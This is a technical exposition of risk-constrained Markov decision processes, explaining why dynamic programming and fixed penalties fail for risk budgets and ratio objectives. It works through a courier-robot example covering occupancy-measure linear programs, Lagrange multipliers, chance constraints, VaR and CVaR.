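# Reward-to-risk ratios in risk-constrained Markov decision processes: why dynamic programming fails and what works instead

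## Markov decision processes, policies and dynamic programming

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of actions whose results depend partly on chance. At each step, an agent is in some state and picks an action, which earns a reward and sets the probability of moving to each state at the next step. Engineers use MDPs to schedule machine repairs, and economists use them to study inventories and investment. In computer science, they are the standard setting for reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error.

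In many of these problems, an action does harm as well as good. For example, a delivery robot that drives faster earns more but also has more collisions. We therefore assign each action in each state a harm cost as well as a reward. A policy π specifies which action to take in each state. R(π) denotes the policy's expected reward, and D(π) denotes its expected risk, which is the expected total (or long-run average) harm cost.

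We can choose a policy π to maximize the reward R(π) regardless of risk, to maximize R(π) while keeping the risk D(π) within a budget b, or to maximize the ratio R(π)/D(π), which is the reward per unit of risk. Zadorojniy, Osogami and Davidovich express all three problems in one notation in *A Rigorous Risk-aware Linear Approach to Extended Markov Ratio Decision Processes*, with safe AI and financial markets in mind.

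The ratio differs from the other two requests, which use total reward and total risk directly. Both totals build up step by step, but their ratio is not a sum of per-step amounts. How good an action is in one state therefore depends on how much reward and risk the agent picks up in all the other states. This makes it difficult to apply dynamic programming, the usual way to solve an MDP, which computes the best value of each state from the values of the states that follow it.

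### States, actions and policies

A finite MDP has finite sets of states and actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from s to s′ after action a. It is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there. The harm cost d(s, a), like the reward, assigns a number to each pair of state and action.

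A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. A randomised policy chooses its action by chance in at least one state. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) also allows policies that depend on the whole history or change their rule over time, and calls a policy stationary if it applies one fixed rule to the current state at all times. With n states and k actions in each, there are kⁿ deterministic stationary policies, so twenty states with two actions each give more than a million. There are infinitely many randomised policies.

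Rewards at different steps have to become one number somehow, and there are three common ways to do it:

- If the process runs in episodes that end, add up the rewards of an episode and take the expectation.
- If it runs forever, multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and add up. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step comes to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.
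- Also for processes without an end, take the average reward per step in the long run.

The discounted and average criteria are closely related. For a steady reward of 1, multiplying the discounted total by 1 − γ gives 1, which is also the average reward. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) shows how, under suitable conditions, the optimality equation for the average follows from the discounted one as γ approaches 1. Expected risk has the same three versions, with d in place of r.

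### A courier robot

A small example shows how the three requests differ. A courier robot works in episodes. At the start of each episode, a fair coin flip assigns it job A or job B, and it then does the job either carefully or fast.

| Job | Action | Reward | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | careful | 4 | 1 |
| A | fast | 10 | 3 |
| B | careful | 2 | 2 |
| B | fast | 5 | 6 |

There are two states and two actions, so there are four deterministic policies. Naming A's action first, "fast-careful" is the policy of doing A fast and B carefully. Its expected reward is ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6 and its expected risk is ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5. The same sums for the others give:

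| Policy | R | D | R/D |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful-careful | 3 | 1.5 | 2.00 |
| fast-careful | 6 | 2.5 | 2.40 |
| careful-fast | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.29 |
| fast-fast | 7.5 | 4.5 | 1.67 |

Plain reward maximisation picks fast-fast, the policy with the most risk as well. The best ratio belongs to fast-careful.

This MDP is very simple because the robot's choice does not affect which job comes next. The robot does not need to plan ahead, which is normally the hard part, so any difficulty in this example comes from the ratio alone.

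### The Bellman equation and what it relies on

Trying out every policy is practical for the courier but for few other problems. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, thought that it requires too much information. To act now, we only need a rule that gives the decision from the current state, not the complete sequence of future decisions.

Bellman derived such rules from his principle of optimality. Whatever the initial state and first decision under an optimal policy, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the resulting state. If they were not, replacing them with better decisions would improve the whole policy.

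For discounted reward, the principle turns into an equation for V(s), the best total that any policy can reach from state s:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], where the sum runs over all next states s′.

In words, the best value of a state is the best available sum of the reward now and the discounted average value of where one goes next. An action that reaches the maximum is a best action in s. For episodes of limited length, γ can be 1, and one works backwards from the last step, with a separate value for each number of steps left. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, studied this recursion for long runs, with the inspection and repair of an ageing machine as his application. He proved that if every decision leaves at least some chance of moving from any state to any other, the best total grows in proportion to the number of steps. The growth per step is the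 best average reward. The long-run version of the equation reads

ξ + h(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ],

where ξ is the best average reward and h(s) measures how much of a head start it is to begin in s.

The recursion has one step for the courier. The best value in A is max(4, 10) = 10, the best value in B is max(2, 5) = 5, and the value before the coin toss is ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5. This takes two comparisons, one per job. With twenty jobs, it would take twenty comparisons instead of a list of about a million policies.

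Bellman presented the principle as intuitive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) states it as a theorem for discounted reward. To prove it, let V solve the Bellman equation, and let any other policy, however complicated, choose the first action. Since V(s) is a maximum over actions, it is at least the expected first reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state. The same inequality holds at each later state, so V(s) is at least the expected discounted reward over n steps plus a remainder with the factor γⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. So no policy earns more than V(s). A policy that always takes a maximising action has equality at every step and earns exactly V(s).

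The theorem therefore shows that, for plain discounted reward, some deterministic stationary policy is at least as good as every policy that randomises or depends on past states and actions.

The equation is also easy to solve in principle. Value iteration starts with any guess for V, substitutes it into the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. By Rawat's figures, reducing the error a hundredfold takes 44 passes at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. Policy iteration computes the exact value of the current policy and then switches to the best action in every state. It typically needs five to ten rounds, whatever γ is.

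Dynamic programming relies on two properties of the objective. The first is that rewards add up. The proof of the Bellman equation repeatedly splits the total reward into the immediate reward and the later rewards, and each split uses the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Luo and Pappas point out that a nonlinear function of several totals breaks this additivity, so the Bellman equation no longer holds.

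The second property is that the best action in a state does not depend on what happens elsewhere. In the equation, the single number V(s′) summarises everything after s′. The equation does not include how the agent got to s or what it does in states it can no longer reach. To maximise reward, the courier should do job A fast, whatever it does in job B. This property follows from the first, but it is the one that makes dynamic programming fast, because it lets us optimise one state at a time.

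Ratios appeared early in this theory as a rule for choosing actions, not as the objective. One of Bellman's examples has two gold mines and one delicate machine. Each use of the machine in a mine either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold left there or permanently wrecks the machine, with chances that differ between the mines. The aim is to maximise the expected amount of gold extracted before the machine breaks. The optimal rule is to pick, at each stage, the mine with the larger ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss. Bellman warned, citing a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro, that this rule fails in more complicated decision processes. Because the objective in the gold-mine problem is an expected total and not a ratio, the Bellman equation applies and can confirm the rule where it holds.

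### Occupancy measures and the linear program

A second way to solve an MDP, which matters more for ratios, uses how often a policy takes each action in each state rather than the value of each state. These expected frequencies, written x(s, a), form the policy's occupancy measure. In episodic problems, x(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s during an episode. In discounted problems, it is the expected count with each occurrence at time t weighted by γᵗ. In average-reward problems, it is the long-run fraction of time the policy spends taking action a in state s.

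The courier has four such numbers. The fast-careful policy takes "fast in A" in half of all episodes and "careful in B" in the other half, so those two numbers are ½ and the other two are 0.

Once x is known, expected reward and expected risk are weighted sums:

R(π) = Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)  and  D(π) = Σ d(s, a) x(s, a).

R and D are both linear in x. For the courier, R = 4x₁ + 10x₂ + 2x₃ + 5x₄ and D = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + 6x₄, where x₃ and x₄ are the entries for job B. Zadorojniy and colleagues use this linearity to treat the discounted and average cases together, since only the definition of x differs between them.

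Not every list of numbers is an occupancy measure. The entries cannot be negative, and visits have to balance, because an agent can only leave a state as often as it enters it. In the discounted case, with ν(s′) for the probability of starting in s′, the balance gives a linear program, that is, a linear quantity to maximise under linear conditions:

maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to Σₐ x(s′, a) = ν(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′, and x(s, a) ≥ 0,

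where the sum on the right runs over all s and a. For average reward, ν and γ drop out and the entries must sum to 1. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, give the version for a fixed number of steps, where the visits to a state at one step must equal the inflow from the step before. For the courier, all that remains of the balance is that the two entries for A sum to ½, and likewise the two for B.

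This program is the dual of a linear program that finds the smallest V satisfying the Bellman equation with "at least" in place of "equals". Rawat traces the approach to work by Manne in 1960 and d'Epenoux in 1963, so it is nearly as old as dynamic programming.

To get a policy back from a solution x, look at one state at a time and divide:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′), with the sum over all actions a′ in s.

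If the agent never visits s, this ratio is 0/0 and any action can be chosen there, as *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) notes. Mifrani and Noll prove that policies and feasible solutions correspond one to one once a convention fixes the action in states that a policy never reaches.

The feasible x form a polytope, a flat-faced solid like a cube but usually in many more dimensions. Its corners, the points that are not a weighted average of two other points in it, are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves this in two parts. First, suppose the measure of a deterministic policy were a weighted average of two other measures. Wherever it is zero, both of the others must be zero too, since no entry is negative. The policies with those measures therefore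 take the same action as the deterministic policy in every state they visit, so all three measures are equal, which is a contradiction. Conversely, for each corner there is a reward function for which that corner is the only optimal point. Every reward function has an optimal deterministic policy, so the corner must be the measure of such a policy.

The result holds in several settings, under different conditions. Luo and Pappas prove it for average cost when the states and actions are finite and every stationary policy settles into a single set of recurring states. Undiscounted total reward is harder to handle because some policies may never finish, making their expected visit counts infinite. For processes with an absorbing end state, *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2023) shows that every finite occupancy measure that is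 not a blend of two others still comes from a deterministic stationary policy.

A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some corner. This gives a second proof that a deterministic policy is enough to maximize plain reward, without using state values.

The courier's polytope is a square. One axis runs from careful to fast in A, the other from careful to fast in B. The four policies in the table are its corners, and all other points are randomised policies. If the robot does B carefully and tosses another fair coin to choose how to do A, its policy is the midpoint between careful-careful and fast-careful. Its reward of 4.5 and risk of 2 are the averages of those two policies' rows in the table.

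Reward and risk are linear in the occupancy measure, but in general they are not linear in the probabilities with which a policy picks its actions. Suppose two policies differ in a single state, and in the long run the first spends half its time there and the second a quarter. A policy whose occupancy measure is midway between theirs must take the first policy's action in that state with probability 2/3, not 1/2, by a formula that Luo and Pappas give. This complication does not arise in the courier example, because a coin decides how often each job comes up, whatever the policy.

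The linear program has another advantage over the Bellman equation: it can take extra linear constraints without changing form. A risk budget is such a constraint because D is linear in x, and *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) writes constrained problems this way, as the same program with extra rows. The ratio R/D cannot be used directly as the objective because it is a quotient of two linear functions of x, and a linear program's objective must be linear.

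## Maximising reward within a risk budget

A constrained MDP is an MDP in which the agent maximises expected reward within a risk budget b:

maximise R(π) subject to D(π) ≤ b.

A problem can have several budgets, each with its own measure of harm. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, gives the example of a self-driving car, whose software has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort.

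In the linear program over occupancy measures, the budget is one extra row:

Σ d(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ b.

The program also covers policies that remember the past. Every policy has an occupancy measure, and its expected reward and risk depend only on that measure. The blog post proves that the stationary policy recovered from this measure has the same measure as the original policy. So as long as the budget limits expected total risk, the agent can't earn more expected reward by using memory.

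We can check whether any policy fits the budget by ignoring the reward, minimising D as in an ordinary MDP, and comparing the minimum with b. The courier's lowest possible risk is 1.5, so no policy meets a budget of 1. Reward and risk must share a discount factor because the factor is part of x. According to the blog post, Feinberg proved in 2000 that with m states and 2m − 1 budgets, each with its own discount factor, even checking whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

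### The courier with a budget of 3

Let b = 3. Two of the courier's four deterministic policies fit this budget: careful-careful, with a risk of 1.5, and fast-careful, with a risk of 2.5. Fast-careful earns the higher reward, 6, and leaves 0.5 of the budget unused.

Doing job A fast instead of carefully adds 6 to the reward and 2 to the risk, a ratio of 3. Doing job B fast adds 3 to the reward and 4 to the risk, a ratio of only 0.75. The robot should therefore use its risk budget on job A first. Doing A fast and B carefully uses 2.5 of the budget and leaves 0.5. Job B comes up in half of the episodes, so always doing it fast would add ½ × 4 = 2 to the expected risk. With 0.5 left, the robot can do job B fast a quarter of the times it comes up.

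The best policy always does job A fast, and does job B fast with probability 0.25 each time it comes up. Its risk is 2.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 3 and its reward is 6 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 6.375. Its occupancy measure is ½ for doing A fast, 0 for doing A carefully, ⅛ for doing B fast, and ⅜ for doing B carefully.

The right action in job B now depends on what happens in job A, even though the robot never faces both jobs in one episode. If the robot had to do job A carefully, it would have 1.5 of its risk budget left for doing job B fast, and would do so with probability 0.75.

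### One coin for one budget

Without a budget, some corner of the polytope is optimal, so some deterministic policy is optimal. A budget b removes the part of the polytope where the risk D exceeds b. This creates new corners where the surface D = b crosses an edge, and the optimum can be at one of them. On the courier's square, the line D = 3 crosses the edge from fast-careful to fast-fast a quarter of the way along.

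For average rewards, Luo and Pappas prove that the two ends of an edge are deterministic policies that differ in exactly one state. A policy on the edge therefore randomises in that state only.

Counting non-zero entries gives the same result. A corner of a linear program has at most as many non-zero entries as there are rows. The discounted problem with n states has n balance conditions and one budget, so at most n + 1 entries of x are non-zero. Each state that the policy visits has at least one of them. This leaves at most one spare entry, so at most one state has two actions with positive probability. States that the policy never visits don't change this, because they drop out together with their rows. The courier example has two balance conditions and one budget, and its optimal x has three non-zero entries.

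More budgets can require more randomisation. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) studies sensor scheduling under limits on how often sensors transmit. It proves that a mixture of r + 1 deterministic policies is enough, where r is the number of linearly independent budgets that bind at the optimum. The classical bound was one more than the total number of budgets, whether or not they bind.

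In that result, the agent randomises only once, by drawing one of the deterministic policies at the start and then following it forever. The courier could draw fast-fast with probability 0.25 and fast-careful with probability 0.75, and keep the result for a whole year. Averaged over the draw, its reward and risk are the same as when it tosses a coin at every job B. The harm in a particular year is very different, though, which matters for the budgets on single runs below.

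The reward an agent loses by using only deterministic policies varies. The courier loses 0.375 out of 6.375, but in an example from the blog post the loss is as large as the gap between the best and the worst policy. Finding the best deterministic policy within a budget is also computationally much harder than solving the linear program.

### The starting distribution

For plain discounted reward, one deterministic policy is best from every starting state, but with a risk budget the best policy can depend on where runs start.

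The blog post shows this with two states, left and right, and a discount factor of 0, so that only the first step counts. Each step earns a reward and a second score, and the expected second score must not be negative. On the right, the agent can only stay, which earns 1 of each. On the left, it can stay and earn 0 of each, or move right for a reward of 1 and a second score of −1. Suppose a run starts on the left with probability β > ½. To meet the constraint, the agent must stay left with probability at least (2β − 1)/β. Staying earns no reward, so the best policy stays with exactly this probability, which is ⅓ for β = 0.6 and ¾ for β = 0.8. The best policy depends on β because the positive second scores from runs that start on the right offset the negative ones from moving right.

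With b = 3.5, the courier robot should do job B fast with probability 0.5 if the jobs are equally likely, and with probability 0.875 if job A comes up in 80% of episodes. With b = 3, the probability doesn't depend on how often each job comes up, because the risk of doing job A fast happens to be exactly 3, so job B must average 3 as well.

In the average-reward setting of Luo and Pappas, the starting distribution does not matter, because each stationary policy reaches the same long-run frequencies wherever it starts.

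### The price of risk

The multiplier λ is the rate at which the best achievable reward grows with the budget. For the courier, it is 3 while b is between 1.5 and 2.5, because extra budget goes into doing job A fast. Between 2.5 and 4.5 it is 0.75, because only job B is left to speed up. Raising the budget from 3 to 3.1 therefore raises the best reward from 6.375 to 6.45. Above 4.5 the multiplier is zero, because doing both jobs fast already fits the budget. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) establishes the same split for a communication problem, where either the unconstrained optimum fits the budget and the multiplier is zero, or the optimum is a mixture of two deterministic policies.

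The price also makes it possible to prove that a policy is optimal. Take any λ ≥ 0 and any policy within the budget. Since D(π) − b is not positive,

R(π) ≤ R(π) − λ(D(π) − b).

The right-hand side is at most its maximum over all policies, including those that exceed the budget. Dynamic programming can find this maximum because the problem is an ordinary MDP in which each action has reward r(s, a) − λd(s, a). Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on the reward of any policy within the budget.

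For the courier, take λ = 0.75. Job A is worth 4 − 0.75 = 3.25 done carefully and 10 − 2.25 = 7.75 done fast. Job B is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 done carefully and 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 done fast. The best average is ½ × 7.75 + ½ × 0.5 = 4.125, and adding λb = 2.25 gives a bound of 6.375. The randomised policy earns exactly this much, so no policy within the budget can earn more. For any finite problem with a feasible policy, linear programming duality guarantees that some λ gives a bound equal to the highest reward achievable within the budget.

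### Why a fixed penalty misses the budget

It is tempting to drop the budget, choose a penalty λ, and maximise R − λD by dynamic programming. This is what happens when someone tunes a "safety penalty" by hand. The courier's best deterministic policy then depends on the penalty as follows:

| Penalty λ | Best deterministic policy | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 3 | careful-careful | 3 | 1.5 |
| between 0.75 and 3 | fast-careful | 6 | 2.5 |
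| below 0.75 | fast-fast | 7.5 | 4.5 |

As λ falls through 0.75, the risk jumps from 2.5 to 4.5. At exactly 0.75, the two policies tie, as does every mixture of them, including the one with a risk of 3. But a method that returns a deterministic policy will return one of the original two, so it cannot achieve a risk of 3 however finely λ is tuned.

The blog post calls the argument for the optimal penalty "seriously flawed" because infinitely many policies can maximise R − λD at the right λ. The constrained optimum is one of them, but most of the others violate the budget or waste part of it. The post compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy does equally well on average, but only the uniform strategy leaves the opponent nothing to exploit afterwards.

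One remedy is to mix the policies on either side of the jump in the right proportion. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) credits Ma and colleagues (1986) with the underlying theorem, which states that with one constraint, some optimal policy is a mixture of two deterministic policies, each optimal for its own value of λ.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a fixed penalty fails more badly. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can only stay or return. An agent that chooses between its two available actions with equal probability everywhere spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal. A deterministic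 policy always leaves the base for the same region, so in the long run it misses one of the two completely, however the rewards are weighted.

The remedy is to keep adjusting λ while the agent acts. After each block of steps, λ goes up if the agent exceeded its risk budget and down if it stayed under, and the agent switches to the best policy for the new λ. For the courier, a block of fast-fast exceeds the budget by 1.5 on average, and a block of fast-careful stays under it by 0.5. Once λ hovers around 0.75, its increases and decreases must roughly cancel, so the courier runs about three blocks of fast-careful for each block of fast-fast, and the average risk is (3 × 2.5 + 4.5)/4 = 3.

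Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the resulting run meets its constraints in the long run with probability one, and that its expected average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum, where η is the step size for λ and B bounds how far one step can be from its target. The proof assumes that some policy meets all constraints with a margin and that each block gives an unbiased estimate of a policy's long-run averages. The result does not cover an agent that stops adjusting λ and keeps its last policy, which may be fast-fast, so the current λ has to be part of the state for as long as the agent acts.

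The difficulty extends beyond these two examples. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a fixed reward for each state and action cannot express goals that are convex functions of the occupancy measure, a class that includes constrained MDPs.

### Budgets on the harm in a single run

A budget on expected risk limits the average harm over many episodes. With b = 3, the courier's best policy does job B fast in one episode out of eight, and the harm in that episode is 6, twice the budget. The average may be all that matters if the harm is scratched paint, but for injuries one would probably want to limit the harm in individual episodes.

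Let C be the total harm in one run, so D(π) = E[C]. The budgets below limit other features of C or the chance of a single bad event.

A budget on reaching a failure state F requires P(the run ever reaches F) ≤ δ. If runs end at failure and there is no discounting, a run can enter F at most once, so this probability equals the expected number of entries, Σ P(F | s, a) x(s, a), where x(s, a) is the expected number of times the run takes action a in state s. The sum is linear in x, so this is an ordinary expected-cost budget with P(F | s, a) as the harm cost. If runs continue after a failure, the state needs an extra yes-or-no variable that records whether a failure has already happened, so that only the first one counts. With discounting, the sum gives too little weight to late failures and understates the probability.

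The budget still couples the states because, as Ayton and Williams (2018) note in *Vulcan*, the best action in one state depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy. This dependence had limited earlier methods to problems with up to millions of states unless they had strong heuristics. Their algorithm replaces the overall limit on risk with a stricter condition on each history separately. It solved a problem with more than 10¹³ states in three minutes, and its solutions were typically within a few percent of the optimum.

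A **chance constraint** limits the probability that total harm exceeds a threshold (P(C > b) ≤ δ). In the courier's one-step episodes, this constraint is linear too. Harm exceeds 5 only when the robot does job B fast, so P(C > 5) is the occupancy entry for that action. Limiting it to 10% means doing B fast with probability 0.2.

With more than one step, the occupancy measure x no longer determines the probability that total harm exceeds a given level. Suppose a run consists of two jobs of type B, each with a harm of 2 if done carefully and 6 if done fast. One policy tosses a coin once and does both jobs the same way, a second tosses a new coin for each job, and a third tosses a coin for the first job and does the second one the other way. Each policy does each job fast half of the time, so all three have the same x, even if it counts the first and second jobs separately. Any function of x,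 linear or not, therefore has the same value for all three. Their expected harm is also the same, at 8, but the probability of a harm above 8 is 50% for the first policy, 25% for the second and zero for the third.

### Adding the running total to the state

What is missing is the harm so far. Adding it to the state, or equivalently adding the remaining budget, makes dynamic programming work again.

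To see how, let the courier do two jobs per run, each assigned by its own fair coin flip, and require that the total harm never exceed 8. This is a chance constraint with δ = 0. Let u be the remaining budget before the second job:

- If u is at least 6, the robot can do either job fast. The second job is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5 on average.
- If u is between 3 and 5, it can still do A fast but has to do B carefully, for an average of 6.
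- If u is 2, it has to do both carefully, for an average of 3.

If the first job is A, doing it fast earns 10 and leaves u = 5, for a total of 16, while doing it carefully earns 4 and leaves u = 7, for a total of 11.5. If it is B, doing it carefully gives 2 + 7.5 = 9.5 and doing it fast gives 5 + 3 = 8. So the robot should do the first job fast if it is A and carefully if it is B, and its expected reward is ½ × 16 + ½ × 9.5 = 12.75.

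When the second job is B, this policy does it fast if the first job was also B and carefully if the first job was A. A policy that depends only on the current job and its place in the run cannot treat these cases differently, and the best such policy earns 12.

The same construction works for δ > 0. The final state of the enlarged MDP shows whether the run exceeded b, so P(C > b) is the expected value of a final cost that equals 1 if it did and 0 otherwise. This expectation is linear in the occupancy measure, so one can constrain it with a row in a linear program, or subtract a penalty λ from the reward of each run that exceeds b. The right λ still has to be found, and the optimal policy may still need to randomise.

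Several recent methods do this. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) lets the policy depend on parameters of the past trajectory as well as the current state, since the constraint concerns the full trajectory. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost for each budget to the state and penalises runs that exceed a budget. With a large enough penalty, every optimal policy of the enlarged problem meets the original budgets, but the penalty may also keep the agent from taking risks that the budgets allow.

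The larger state space requires more computation. If harms are whole numbers, a threshold of b multiplies the number of states by up to b + 2, with one copy for each remaining amount from 0 to b and one for runs that have overshot. With several budgets, these factors multiply. With discounting, a remaining budget of u becomes (u − d)/γ after a harm of d, where dividing by γ restates the budget in terms of the next step. The remaining budget can then take a continuous range of values, so a program has to put it on a grid or approximate the value function.

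### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) comes from finance, where banks use it to set capital requirements. For a harm C and a tail share δ, it is the smallest level that C stays within with probability at least 1 − δ:

VaR(C) = the smallest c with P(C ≤ c) ≥ 1 − δ.

A budget VaR(C) ≤ b is equivalent to the chance constraint P(C > b) ≤ δ, so it needs the same addition to the state. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, use this link between quantiles and probabilities to maximise the VaR of the reward. For the total reward over a fixed number of steps, they add to the state the amount still needed to reach the target. For the reward of a single step in the long run, they add nothing, because the share of steps with reward below a target is a long-run average, which an ordinary MDP can optimise.

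VaR does not depend on how bad the worst runs are, only on how many there are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm in the worst share δ of runs. Written for harm, its formula is

CVaR(C) = min over η of { η + E[(C − η)₊] / δ },

where (y)₊ is y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. Take the courier's best policy for b = 3 and look at the worst fifth of its episodes. A harm of 6 occurs in 12.5% of all episodes, and the other 7.5% needed to fill the fifth have a harm of 3. The average over this fifth is (0.125 × 6 + 0.075 × 3)/0.2 = 4.875. The VaR for the same fifth is 3. The policy therefore meets a VaR budget of 3 but not a CVaR budget of 3.

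CVaR is never below VaR, so any policy that meets a CVaR budget also meets the VaR budget with the same b and δ. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz point out that CVaR is the smallest convex risk measure that is never below VaR.

For a fixed η, the excess (C − η)₊ depends only on the final running total, so its expectation is linear in the enlarged occupancy measure. The best η differs between policies, so one has to search over η, solving a linear program for each value and keeping the best result. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) also combine an outer search over one number with dynamic programming on states that include the running total, but they treat CVaR as an objective rather than a budget. They credit the approach to Bäuerle and Ott (2011).

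Both apparent ways to avoid tracking the running total have flaws. Applying CVaR anew at every step gives a Bellman equation on the original states, but the result does not necessarily measure the worst runs as a whole, and Muni and colleagues note that it often leads to very cautious policies. Chow and colleagues (2015) proposed a recursion over risk levels, but Hau and colleagues (2023) found that it optimises the wrong objective.

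CVaR is easier to maximise when it applies to the reward of a single step in the long run. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) solves that problem without keeping a running total of reward. It also finds, by counting rows in a linear program, that at most one state requires randomisation.

| Budget | Formula | Linear in the original x? | Add to the state |
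|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | E[C] ≤ b | yes | nothing |
| Ever reaching failure | P(reach F) ≤ δ | yes, if runs end at failure and there is no discounting | whether failure has happened, if runs continue |
| Chance constraint | P(C > b) ≤ δ | no | running total or remaining budget |
| Value at risk | VaR(C) ≤ b | no | the same |
| Conditional value at risk | CVaR(C) ≤ b | no | running total, with a search over η |

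The table covers total harm over runs of several steps. The expected-harm and chance budgets both limit E[g(C)] for some function g, which is why the running total is enough for them. Variance does not have this form because it contains the square of an expectation.

### A budget that holds only on average

In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) measured how often individual episodes exceed a harm budget that the policy meets on average. They trained agents on CarGoal1, a simulated-car navigation task from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with the standard harm limit of 25 per episode. Some agents had a budget on expected harm, E[C] ≤ 25. Others had a budget on the expected excess, E[(C − 25)₊], which counts only harm above the limit. Each row below averages five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

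| Agent | Reward | Average harm | Runs above 25 | Average harm in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-harm budget, no running total | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Expected-harm budget, with running total | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess budget, with running total | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess budget, trained for 25 only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The agent in the second row meets its budget with an average harm of 24.4, but more than a third of its runs exceed the limit of 25, and those runs average nearly double the limit. The agent in the third row differs only in its budget. It earns 0.7 points less reward than the second agent, but its share of runs above the limit is about three quarters lower, and its expected excess is about 0.6 instead of 7.6. It earns 3.4 points less than the plain constrained agent in the first row.

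The running total in these agents starts at minus the budget. For the agents in the second and third rows, this starting value was drawn at random during training, so one trained policy works for a range of budgets. The agent in the last row was trained for a single budget. It exceeds its budget least often, but it also earns the least.

These results come from training and are not guaranteed. Limiting the expected excess to zero would rule out every run above 25, but the training allows a small tolerance and uses estimates, and 9.4% of the third agent's runs still exceed 25. Moghimi and Ávila Pires name the lack of theoretical analysis as the main limitation of their method.

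### Flipping-based policies

The chance constraints so far each set a single limit for the whole run, evaluated at its start. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) handles such a limit on the chance of leaving the safe region by drawing a complete deterministic policy at random before the run begins. Every policy it can draw must be optimal for the cost plus the safety term weighted by λ. Otherwise, replacing a suboptimal policy with an optimal one would improve the mixture.

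Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study a limit that applies again at every step. Whenever the current state is safe, the next T states must all be safe with probability at least 1 − α:

P(the states at steps k + 1, …, k + T are all safe | the state at step k is safe) ≥ 1 − α, for every k.

They prove that some optimal stationary policy chooses between at most two actions in each state by tossing a biased coin, with the actions and the bias depending on the state. They call this a flipping-based policy. It can use a coin in every state, whereas a single budget on expected harm requires a coin in at most one state.

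The proof considers one state at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the expected future reward of taking action a in state s and following the optimal policy afterwards, and let S(s, a) be the corresponding probability of staying safe for the next T steps. The best distribution over actions in s maximises the average of Q while keeping the average of S at or above 1 − α. This is a linear problem with one safety constraint, so the best distribution needs at most two actions. Suppose the fast action in some state has Q = 10 and S = 0.90, the careful one has Q = 4 and S = 0.99, and the required probability of staying safe is 0.96. The best distribution then chooses the fast action with probability ⅓, which gives an average Q of 6.

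The theorem covers continuous states and actions. It assumes that rewards and dynamics are continuous, that the action set is compact, and that a run has zero probability of just touching the border of the safe region. It does not directly provide an algorithm, because Q and S both depend on the unknown optimal policy. For practical use, Shen and colleagues replace the constraint with a stricter budget on expected cumulative harm, for which training algorithms already exist, and prove that a flipping-based policy is also optimal for that problem.

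## What a reward-to-risk ratio asks for

It is often unclear how large a risk budget should be. An alternative that needs no budget is to look for the policy with the most reward per unit of risk:

maximise R(π)/D(π), where D(π) > 0.

For the courier, this is fast-careful, with a ratio of 2.4.

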